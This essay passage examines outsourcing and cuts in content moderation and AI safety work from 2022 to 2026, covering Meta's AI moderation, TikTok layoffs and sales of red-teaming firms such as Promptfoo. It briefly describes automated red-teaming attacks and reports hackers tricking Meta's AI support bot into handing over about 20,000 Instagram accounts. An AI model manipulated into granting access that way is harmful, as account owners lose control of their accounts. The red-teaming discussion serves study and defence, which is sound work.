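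Errors and gaps in language coverage seem to result mostly from low spending, but this is hard to separate from outsourcing because Facebook outsourced partly to save money. If a contract reviewer cost $50,000 a year and an employee $100,000, bringing all 15,000 reviewers in-house would have cost an extra $750 million, about 4% of Facebook's 2019 profit. For the same money, Facebook could have hired 15,000 more contract reviewers and given everyone twice as long for each decision. Zaicev's experience suggests that the extra time might have helped users at least as much as bringing reviewers in-house.

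The strongest argument against outsourcing is the loss of knowledge. Separate buildings, inexperienced supervisors and constant arguments over scores made it harder for reviewers to learn from Facebook's experts or tell them anything. Contractors also had the incentive that Hart and colleagues describe, which is to save money on things that a contract measures badly, such as training. Still, Facebook often failed to act even when activists in Sri Lanka and partners in Ethiopia reported problems to it directly.

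There is hardly any good evidence comparing outsourced moderation with in-house moderation. The 12 employees who moderated Facebook in 2009 worked on a much smaller and simpler site. In 2017, ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 decisions that its readers thought were wrong, and Facebook admitted that 22 were mistakes, but nobody ran the same exercise on decisions by employees. Academic research hasn't filled the gap. In *Bridging Theory & Practice*, Knittel and Menking reviewed 75 academic works on online harassment and found none that analysed posts a platform had removed, and little about paid moderators.

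When contractors' reviewers went home because of the pandemic in March 2020, Zuckerberg gave the most sensitive content, including posts about suicide and child exploitation, to full-time employees. Barrett takes this as a sign that Zuckerberg trusted employees more. It may also have been the only practical choice, since Facebook didn't want contractors' reviewers handling users' private material at home. The change could have allowed a comparison of the two groups' error rates, but Barrett doesn't report one.

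Platforms could still run a proper comparison of employees and contractors at little cost. A platform could divide one language's queue at random between the two groups, give both the same time, tools and access to specialists, and have other reviewers recheck a sample of decisions without knowing who made them.

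## Staff cuts and the move from moderation contractors to AI, 2022 to 2026

Platforms haven't published a fair comparison of employees and contractors, but since 2022 several have cut one or both. These cuts give a rough test of the claim that buying safety work weakens a company's own ability to do it. If the claim is right, companies that relied heavily on contractors should have had few safety staff of their own before the cuts, and a company that drops its contractors should have to build up its own teams.

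### Twitter after the takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later required the company to report how many safety staff it had before and after the purchase. The table uses figures from the regulator's *Key Findings Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). The drop in safety engineers had happened by May 2023, according to ACS's *X shedding safety staff reinstating banned accounts*.

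| Staff worldwide | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

Twitter kept most of its contractors but dismissed most of its safety engineers, who could change the product. It had about ten moderators for each safety engineer before the takeover and 43 afterwards. This is a little surprising, since companies hire contractors partly for flexibility. One possible reason is that a backlog of unreviewed posts is obvious within days, while a missing engineer may go unnoticed until something new goes wrong.

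The "before" column is more relevant to the claim about outsourcing. Contractors already made up 96% of Twitter's moderators, so the company had few reviewers of its own to learn from. But after years of outsourcing review work, it still had 279 safety engineers. A new owner made deep cuts to that engineering staff within a few months.

The figures can't show how much the cuts harmed users, because X changed its policies at the same time. It reinstated banned accounts, including just under 200 that Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct. Any later rise in hate speech could be due to the reinstatements, the staff cuts or both.

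### Did laid-off staff sell the work back?

Meta, Google and Amazon also made cuts or froze hiring in 2022 and 2023, and start-ups run by former platform employees were soon selling moderation software. This sequence alone does not show that the platforms dismissed their safety teams and then bought the same work back from them.

The layoffs probably supplied moderation software firms more with staff than with founders. Bernard found that the leading firms, including the one that former Meta employees founded, started during the trust and safety boom of 2017 to 2021, so their founders left before the layoffs. Trust Lab, which former Google employees started, already had five of the ten largest platforms as customers by July 2023.

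The layoffs also left platforms with fewer engineers, making them less willing and less able to build their own tools. This made renting more attractive, but tight budgets slowed some vendors' deals. Vendors didn't want to tell Bernard which of their clients' teams they might be replacing. One person at the conference suggested that few engineers would miss the jobs, since work closer to the core product carries more prestige.

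This makes it hard to tell whether vendors filled a gap left by staff cuts or helped cause the cuts. A company that loses its engineers and then rents tools ends up looking the same as one that rents tools and then lets its engineers go. Bernard's account fits the first explanation better for 2022 and 2023, though vendors had reasons to describe events that way.

### What a vendor can't change

Vendors sell only part of what the platforms lost in the staff cuts. Sahar Massachi, who co-founded the Integrity Institute, calls the missing part "integrity design". In *How to save social media*, Massachi compares it to urban planning and argues that companies should put it ahead of content moderation. The people who do this work seldom rule on individual posts. Massachi's examples in IDDP's *Applying Industry Integrity Experience to Tech Reform* are deciding how much weight a retweet should have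 and making it harder for users to spam.

A second essay, Massachi's *Understand Integrity Work in Social Media Companies to Make Them Change*, explains why such changes are hard to keep. When a platform has tuned every setting for growth, a safety change will nearly always reduce growth. Every other team then has a reason to reverse the change, and may do so without knowing what it was for. Suppose a platform limits new accounts to ten invitations a day, which cuts spam by a third and activity by 1%. A year later, a growth team testing settings one at a time finds that removing the limit raises activity by 1%. Unless someone is there to explain that the limit reduces spam, the team may remove it.

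An outside vendor is badly placed to do this. It can flag spam, but it usually doesn't attend the meeting where the growth team proposes to lift the limit, and it can't veto the change. A good vendor could at least report that spam had risen, if someone at the client still had the job of reading the report. Employees are no guarantee either, because they can also be overruled. Massachi's argument is mostly about authority inside the company, which neither hiring nor dropping a vendor will provide.

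### Meta replaces contractors with its own AI

Meta's plan to rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement is a more direct test. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would make this change over the next few years and strengthen its "internal systems and workforce". Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes Meta's new AI tools as built on large language models.

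Under Meta's plan, AI would take over repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic material, and work where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales. Experts would train and test the systems, and people would still play a key part in decisions such as reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed current methods. If the plan worked, fewer people would have to watch the kind of material that moderators blame for their PTSD.

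A week before Meta promised to strengthen its workforce, Reuters had reported that the company was planning to lay off 20% or more of its staff, partly to offset the cost of AI. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* quotes a Meta spokesperson calling that story speculative. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) later reported that executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and again in November. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but dropped the November round after a staff revolt and disappointing results from its AI agents. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) puts the cut at about 8,000 jobs, with another 7,000 employees reshuffled. These figures don't show how many of the affected employees worked on safety.

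In June the Financial Times reported that Meta's change in moderation was going much faster than "the next few years" had suggested. 凤凰网科技's summary, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), cites four people familiar with the plan, who said that language models had already taken over about half of human review requests that year. Human review of some types of content could fall by more than 90%, and the change might save Meta billions of dollars a year.

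Some coverage overstated the 90% figure, which refers to a share of the work. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents it as a share of the staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also has a broad headline, but its text limits the figure to the review workload for specific content formats.

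AI can reduce the number of items a team reviews by much more than it reduces the team's work. Suppose a team reviews 900 easy items at 30 seconds each and 100 hard ones at five minutes each. If AI takes 90% of the easy items, the team has 81% fewer items to review but only 43% less work. A company that cut the team by 81% would leave the remaining reviewers with far too little time for the hardest decisions.

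Hutchinson reports that in the same months, hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot into giving them access. The bot was not a moderation system, so the breach is little evidence of how well AI judges posts. But it does show that an AI replacement can make mistakes its predecessors didn't, and a test that only compares AI with reviewers on the reviewers' old tasks will miss them.

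### What Meta's employees described

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation had become "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one of them had repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem before learning that the teams no longer existed. Employees said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts. Users also found it harder to get such mistakes fixed, even if they knew someone at the company.

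Summaries of the Guardian's story disagree about the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or even half of their former staff left, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some teams lost half or two-thirds. In both versions, some teams lost half their staff. People who speak to a newspaper may come from the worst-affected teams, and other teams may have grown, but a report that a team was disbanded is fairly concrete.

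Meta disputed the account. It denied that politics affected its enforcement, pointed out that users can appeal, and said that in its latest tests the new systems made fewer mistakes than people.

### Meta's figures from March and November

Meta had also published test results in March, and those looked much better.

| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Adult sexual solicitation | An average; Meta didn't list the types of content |
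| Compared with | Meta's review teams | "Humans" |
| Violations found | About twice as many | 10% more |
| Mistakes | Rate down by more than 60% | 13% fewer |

The March result covers one type of content, which Meta chose to publicise and which was presumably among its best. The November result is an average, so it is a better guide to moderation as a whole. The smaller figures therefore don't show that the AI got worse.

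An average can still hide what the employees complained about. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of cases, roughly the rate Zuckerberg admitted to in 2018. The AI lowers this to 8% for the 90% of posts in well-served languages and raises it to 15% for the rest. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, which is exactly 13% lower than before. Meta could truthfully report an improvement while speakers of the remaining languages saw 50% more mistakes. In March, Meta said its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but they may not judge posts well in all of them.

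The number of posts checked also matters, because total mistakes can rise even when the error rate falls. If reviewers check a million posts and get 10% wrong, they make 100,000 mistakes. An AI that checks two million posts and gets 8.7% wrong makes 174,000, so users and staff would see more mistakes.

The comparison also depends on the reviewers. A system that outperforms contract moderators working quickly might not outperform an employee with time to think. "10% more violations" also doesn't show how many violations the system misses. If people found 50 of every 100 violations, the AI would find 55 and miss 45.

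One of Meta's March figures measures how much harm reached users, which a comparison with reviewers doesn't. When Meta tested one of its systems more broadly, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%, a modest gain.

Outsiders can't check any of these figures from what Meta has released. Neither statement gives the number of posts, the languages, or who decided what counted as a mistake. One outside group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The rise fits the employees' account, but it may partly reflect more people reporting cases to the group. The totals also don't show which takedowns were wrong.

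Regulators may be able to learn more. In November 2026, a British court rejected a challenge by Meta, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for data on their moderation. Law360 UK's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the companies had failed to show the requests were disproportionately burdensome. Ofcom could ask for error rates by language, though the public would benefit only if the regulator published some of the data.

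### TikTok cuts the people who write the rules

On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut 667 of its own staff in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that most of the cuts would fall on the trust and safety department, which serves Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. TikTok had already cut about 300 moderation jobs in the Netherlands, 150 in Germany and 300 in London in 2025.

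The Irish cuts go well beyond staff who review individual posts. In an open letter, the union Data-CWU said the jobs at risk include those of specialists who write TikTok's rules, experts on local languages and markets, and staff who handle child abuse material, violent extremism and self-harm. A union fighting layoffs will naturally stress the most valuable jobs, but if its list is accurate, TikTok is cutting work that even outsourcing firms tell their clients to keep. The announcement came just as the European Commission was accusing TikTok of failing to protect minors.

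TikTok defends its staff cuts partly by pointing to automation. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That percentage covers only removed videos, so it doesn't measure how many harmful videos went undetected or how many removals were correct. The remaining 3% would still be about 5.6 million videos in three months, or some 62,000 a day.

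Some of the dismissed London moderators are contesting the cuts. Lynda Ouazar, who spent three years as a TikTok moderator, told Elton that people protect the public from what the algorithm misses, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Ouazar described what the job involved, but only TikTok has the records needed to check whether more of this material now gets through.

### How much outsourcing had to do with it

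Meta's case suggests that ending outsourcing doesn't by itself rebuild a company's capacity. The money saved on contractors can go to data centres or profit instead of new safety staff. Meta cut its workforce two months after promising to strengthen it, and by November some safety teams were smaller than before.

Meta may have gained a different kind of capacity, because its engineers can inspect an in-house model, rerun it on last year's posts and correct it without renegotiating a contract. But they still need someone to notice when the model has misclassified a slur in Amharic, and reviewers and regional specialists provided that knowledge. A company could easily improve its tools while reducing the number of people who can spot their errors.

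None of these cases isolates the effect of outsourcing. Twitter had a new owner with different views on speech. Meta was cutting costs to pay for AI and had new technology that could do some of the work. It had also changed its enforcement in 2025 to concentrate on illegal and severe content, which reduces the need for reviewers, whether they are employees or contractors. TikTok cut employees in Dublin, so keeping the work in-house didn't protect it. Israel also reports that the platforms are moving some of the work to countries with lower costs, which may mean new contractors as well as AI.

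Staff at other companies were less gloomy, at least in 2025. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* reports that trust and safety workers at a professional conference said their jobs were mostly the same despite the big platforms' policy changes. New laws had forced their companies to pay attention to child safety, and the workers were busy adding age checks. People who had already lost their jobs were probably underrepresented at the conference, and some attendees feared losing theirs if they spoke out. But the workers' experience suggests that a legal duty can keep a safety team at work even when executives have lost interest in it.

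## How AI companies buy, build and lose safety suppliers

Meta brought moderation in-house by replacing contractors with its own AI. An AI company can also bring safety work in-house by buying the supplier. This matters to everyone else who relies on the supplier, because its new owner has interests of its own. Several firms that test or protect AI systems were sold in 2026.

### Promptfoo joins OpenAI

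On March 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a red-teaming firm. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo's software sends messages to a client's application as an attacker would. When an attack works, the software records it, analyses why it succeeded and uses the result to try a harder one.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, although the company had only 23 people. According to The Next Web, Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, so OpenAI was buying a tool that some of its main rivals used.

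Webster and D'Angelo promised that the software would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers, and that the team would go on serving its customers. OpenAI also pledged to keep the current MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code. OpenAI can't take back the versions people already have, but it could slow work on the free tool and reserve the best new attacks for Frontier, its platform for business agents. Neither announcement says how long the promises will last.

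So far OpenAI seems to have kept them. Promptfoo still describes its software as MIT licensed and advertises that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a new release on October 25 and code changes as late as November 9. The free edition allows up to 10,000 test attacks a month. Eight months is a short time to judge by, though, and a company that wanted to neglect the free version would probably do it gradually.

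Users of OpenAI's own testing service, Evals, were the ones who lost a product. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the closure on June 3, 180 days before the shutdown scheduled for November 30, and planned to stop users editing their tests on October 31. OpenAI recommended Promptfoo as the replacement, so the purchase had probably made Evals redundant.

In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells users to rebuild their tests by hand and to check each rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially if the grader is a language model. Automated graders can score identical answers very differently, so a company could easily mistake a change of grader for a change in its chatbot. In *Deprecation notice*, a user called cboisen couldn't find a button for exporting tests that they had read about.

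Gonzales (2026) warns in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* of a worse outcome, in which a company's release process approves a new version even though a test it depends on no longer runs. To catch this, someone at the company has to know that the test existed and notice that it has stopped.

### Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI

Haize Labs, a supplier to the frontier labs, changed direction after it was sold. It started in 2024, worked with the labs on red teaming and safeguards, and sold monitoring software to large businesses. On September 17, 2026, Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, announced that it had bought Haize. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that the team has become Beacon's applied AI research group and that Haize's chief executive will lead the AI system Beacon uses across its companies.

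Beacon owns 45 software companies, which serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, including campgrounds and construction firms. With that much work to do for its owner, Haize's team will have less time for outside clients. The labs that used Haize may have to find another supplier. They can hire one fairly easily, but it will be harder to replace people who have spent months learning how the labs' models fail.

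The public may still gain from the sale. Frontier labs have their own safety researchers and can choose among several outside testers, while a campground's software supplier would be unlikely to hire an outside tester. If Haize's team does similar work at Beacon, it may prevent more harm there than it did as one of a lab's many testers.

Enkrypt AI's red teaming and guardrail products stayed on the market after the company was sold. Anaconda, best known for distributing software packages to programmers, announced the purchase on August 4 (Anaconda, 2026). It said that Enkrypt's existing products, plans and support would not change, but also that the two companies were working towards a single platform. In November, Agent Security Index still listed Enkrypt's public prices, from a free plan to $1,499 a month. Enkrypt's clients have lost nothing obvious so far, but they should probably ask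 whether they will still be able to buy the guardrail separately once the combined platform is ready.

### Security companies as buyers

Large security companies started buying AI safety vendors before OpenAI did. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describes buying expertise on AI agents as the main trend in the industry's deals in the first half of 2026. The table gives the date each buyer announced its purchase.

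| Buyer | Firm | Date | Fate of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Became part of Cisco's AI Defense |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Planned as part of the Prisma AIRS security platform |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | Planned as part of the Infinity security platform |
| Zscaler | SPLX | November 2025 | Still listed as a red-teaming product a year later |
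| Akamai | LayerX | May 2026 | Planned as an addition to Akamai's controls on how employees use AI |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | November 2026 | Planned as part of the Falcon security platform |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | November 2026 | Planned as part of Falcon Guardian, which oversees AI agents |

CrowdStrike's purchases of Fiddler AI and Dreadnode are the most recent. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, reports that they will add testing before launch and monitoring afterwards to CrowdStrike's platform. The reported combined price is $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

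CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026) attributes about four-fifths of the reported $495 million price of CrowdStrike's two acquisitions to Fiddler, which leaves roughly $100 million for Dreadnode. Fiddler's products include filters that run on every request, while Dreadnode attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The price gap may reflect the size of the two firms more than the value of testing.

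CrowdStrike plans to use the weaknesses that Dreadnode finds to recommend security improvements. This should get findings to the client's security staff quickly. It also gives CrowdStrike an incentive to recommend improvements that it sells, similar to the incentive of a vendor that offers both red teaming and guardrails.

OpenAI tests models it makes itself, which security companies don't usually do, and it may buy more testers. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

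### What a client loses when its tester is sold

The most obvious loss is independence. Suppose a bank uses Promptfoo to choose between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, so it profits if the bank chooses its model. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, a piece of investor research, argues that businesses using several models therefore have a reason to prefer a tester that no model provider owns. The argument is sensible, but nobody seems to have published evidence that customers have left Promptfoo for this reason.

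The test could favour OpenAI without anyone rigging it. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against each model. OpenAI then trains its model against half the attacks in the library, and the success rate for those falls to 1%. The test now measures a 3% success rate against OpenAI's model, the average of 1% and 5%, although the model is no safer against any other attack. The model has improved, but by less than the test suggests if real attackers have many methods outside the library.

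Open source code is a partial defence, because Anthropic can also read the attacks and train against them. It wouldn't help with attacks that OpenAI kept inside Frontier.

Confidentiality is less of a concern with Promptfoo than with many services. According to its project page, evaluations run on the user's own machine, so Anthropic's staff can use the tool without giving OpenAI their results. If a testing vendor stores a client's records on the vendor's servers, the client has reason to check whether a new owner can see them.

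Clients can gain from a sale too. Webster and D'Angelo say that OpenAI gives them more resources and access to research on the models, which should help them find faults earlier and trace their causes. Promptfoo had raised about $23.4 million from investors, but young companies often run out of money, so a tool may well last longer with a rich owner than as an independent product.

A client can also limit the damage in advance by keeping its test prompts, expected answers and past results in its own files, so that a new supplier can use them. It can run a sample of the tests through a second tool. Agent Security Index lists several free tools, including garak from NVIDIA and PyRIT from Microsoft, which both have commercial interests in AI, and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models. But someone at the client has to run the second tool and work out why its results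 differ.

Even the largest labs may find some suppliers hard to leave. Mercor, which finds human experts to help train AI models, suffered a data breach. Its chief executive claimed that frontier labs had since expanded their business with the company, and that annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months (Lazarus, 2026). Lazarus suggests that the labs are either remarkably loyal or have nowhere else to go at that scale. Revenue alone isn't enough to tell which, because demand for experts was growing anyway.

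### Alternatives to a specialist vendor

OpenAI builds much of its own protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company aligns its models in training, contains them during research, blocks harmful use and monitors what the models do. OpenAI has also let outside assessors examine some of this work. Most deployers could not build this much themselves, but they have three cheaper ways to avoid using a specialist vendor.

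The easiest option is to use the filter that comes with a rented model or cloud account. It needs no new contract and hardly any engineering, but the client still needs someone to set the thresholds, test the filter on its own messages and deal with flagged conversations. The POLY-GUARD results showed that bundled filters can miss most violations of an industry's own rules, so a bank that switches one on without testing it may have very little protection.

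Bundled filters also change on the provider's timetable. On April 28, 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would shut down its older text moderation models in six months and that they should switch to a newer model. A score of 0.7 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.7 from the old one, so a careful client would have had to choose its thresholds again. A client with nobody to do this could have switched models and kept the old thresholds.

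Another option is a safety model with open weights, such as Qwen3Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Nobody can withdraw a model that the client has downloaded, and the client can test it as harshly as it likes. The client needs an engineer to host and maintain the model, and people who can write a policy and label examples. It also has to decide when the model is out of date.

Downloading a model with free weights saves less money than it seems to. At Amazon's 2024 price of $0.15 per 1,000 short messages, checking a million messages a day costs about $55,000 a year. Even if a downloaded model cost nothing to run, the saving might not pay for one engineer. At ten million messages a day, Amazon's filter would cost about $550,000 a year, and the case for hosting a model would be much stronger.

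Shared tools can fill some of the gaps around the filter. ROOST, a nonprofit launched in 2025, publishes open-source software for trust and safety teams. Its tools include Osprey, a system for writing and running rules that Discord originally built, and Coop, a console for human reviewers. These replace part of what a tooling vendor sells, and the published code stays available even if a company is taken over. The client needs engineers to connect the tools to its service, reviewers to use them and someone to write the rules. It also needs a plan for failures at night, since free software doesn't come with a support contract.

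All three options suit a company that has some staff and little money. The pharmacy chain has no engineers to host a model and no reviewers to staff a console, so a vendor that knows its business may be the safer choice. The chain would still have to review its own incidents and decide what to change.

### Red teaming and the moderation precedent

Social media companies also began by handling safety themselves. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that red teaming is starting to repeat the history of content moderation. All four researchers work at Microsoft Research but say they used no internal company information.

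Engineers and other employees at platforms first decided which harms to look for, and they often underestimated harms to women and minorities. AI companies have started in much the same way, with similar lists of harms and little public discussion of who decides what belongs on them.

Platforms passed moderation to contract workers whom the public rarely saw, and Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies beginning to do the same with red teaming. Anthropic's early researchers, for instance, asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly and then judge its answers. Smaller companies that can't afford their own red team may hire specialist firms instead. Splitting work among contractors in many countries makes it harder for outsiders to learn who does the work and for the workers to defend their rights.

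Red teaming may also harm people in ways that moderation doesn't, because a red-teamer may have to think like a trafficker or a racist and invent abuse, while a moderator looks at abuse others produced. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress people feel after acting against their own moral code. They also criticise treating an event as safe because nobody used the therapists on call, since people may avoid help out of stigma or not know about it.

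Automation may not solve this. It can reduce the number of people exposed to the worst material, but Gillespie and colleagues think it could also make the remaining workers easier to forget and could draw money away from their care.

The article is an essay based on earlier research. It says that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and cites one study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar difficulties. It doesn't blame outsourcing for everything, because employees may also be unable to refuse a red-teaming task, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from complaining in public.

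### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The closest link between the two industries is Sama, which labelled text for OpenAI while also moderating Facebook posts. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such material.

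OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said its rate also had to cover supervisors, benefits and other costs. Workers told TIME they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which would leave two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, which would leave nearly eight minutes. The passages ran from about 100 words to more than 1,000.

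Some workers said the material left them with lasting distress. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after collecting images for OpenAI in a separate project. Some of those images were illegal. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had not asked for illegal images.

This is good evidence for what Gillespie and colleagues say about labour, because the same contractor did similar work at similar wages. It is much weaker evidence that outsourcing reduced OpenAI's ability to do safety work. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after Sama stopped. A filter trained on labelled examples can keep working after the labellers leave, whereas Facebook needed people to make new decisions every day. OpenAI may have lost the workers' knowledge of which passages were hard to classify and why, but nobody outside the two companies can tell whether that mattered.

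### Where the comparison breaks down

Red-team findings are more valuable than an equal number of moderation decisions, provided they reach someone who can act on them, because each finding can often fix more. Removing a threatening post doesn't stop other users from writing similar ones, but if a red team finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm, the company that trained it may be able to change the model so that it stops doing this for everyone.

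A deployer can change only the parts of a system it controls. OpenAI can retrain its own model, while the pharmacy can only change its chatbot's instructions, add a filter or stop the chatbot from discussing doses. For any other change, the pharmacy has to wait for the model's maker.

Many companies that deploy AI never had a safety team to lose. Facebook's reviewers once worked near the people who wrote its rules, until outsourcing separated them. A retailer launching its first chatbot has no such reviewers, so hiring a red team probably adds to what it knows. The main risk is that it will buy a test every year and never hire anyone who understands the results. This is harder to notice than a layoff because the number of safety staff doesn't change.

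The scale also differs. Ofcom's model exercise needed only a dozen people, while Facebook had thousands of reviewers. Abuse monitoring is much closer to content moderation, because its queue grows with the number of users and someone has to clear it every day. If AI companies repeat the platforms' mistakes, reviewers of flagged conversations seem more likely to suffer than the specialists who test a model before launch.

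There is very little direct evidence about in-house safety capacity at AI companies. No public study appears to compare a company's safety staffing, knowledge or time taken to fix problems before and after it hires a vendor. Twitter's staffing figures are public because an Australian regulator demanded them, but nobody has obtained a similar record of AI companies' safety teams. Gillespie and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how many of the problems red teams find get fixed.

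The closure of Evals offers an unusual chance to learn more, because every company that used it had to replace its tests by the same date. Researchers could ask these companies how many tests they rebuilt, how long it took, who did the work and whether the new graders agreed with the old ones. They could then compare companies that had written their own tests with those that had paid someone else to do it.
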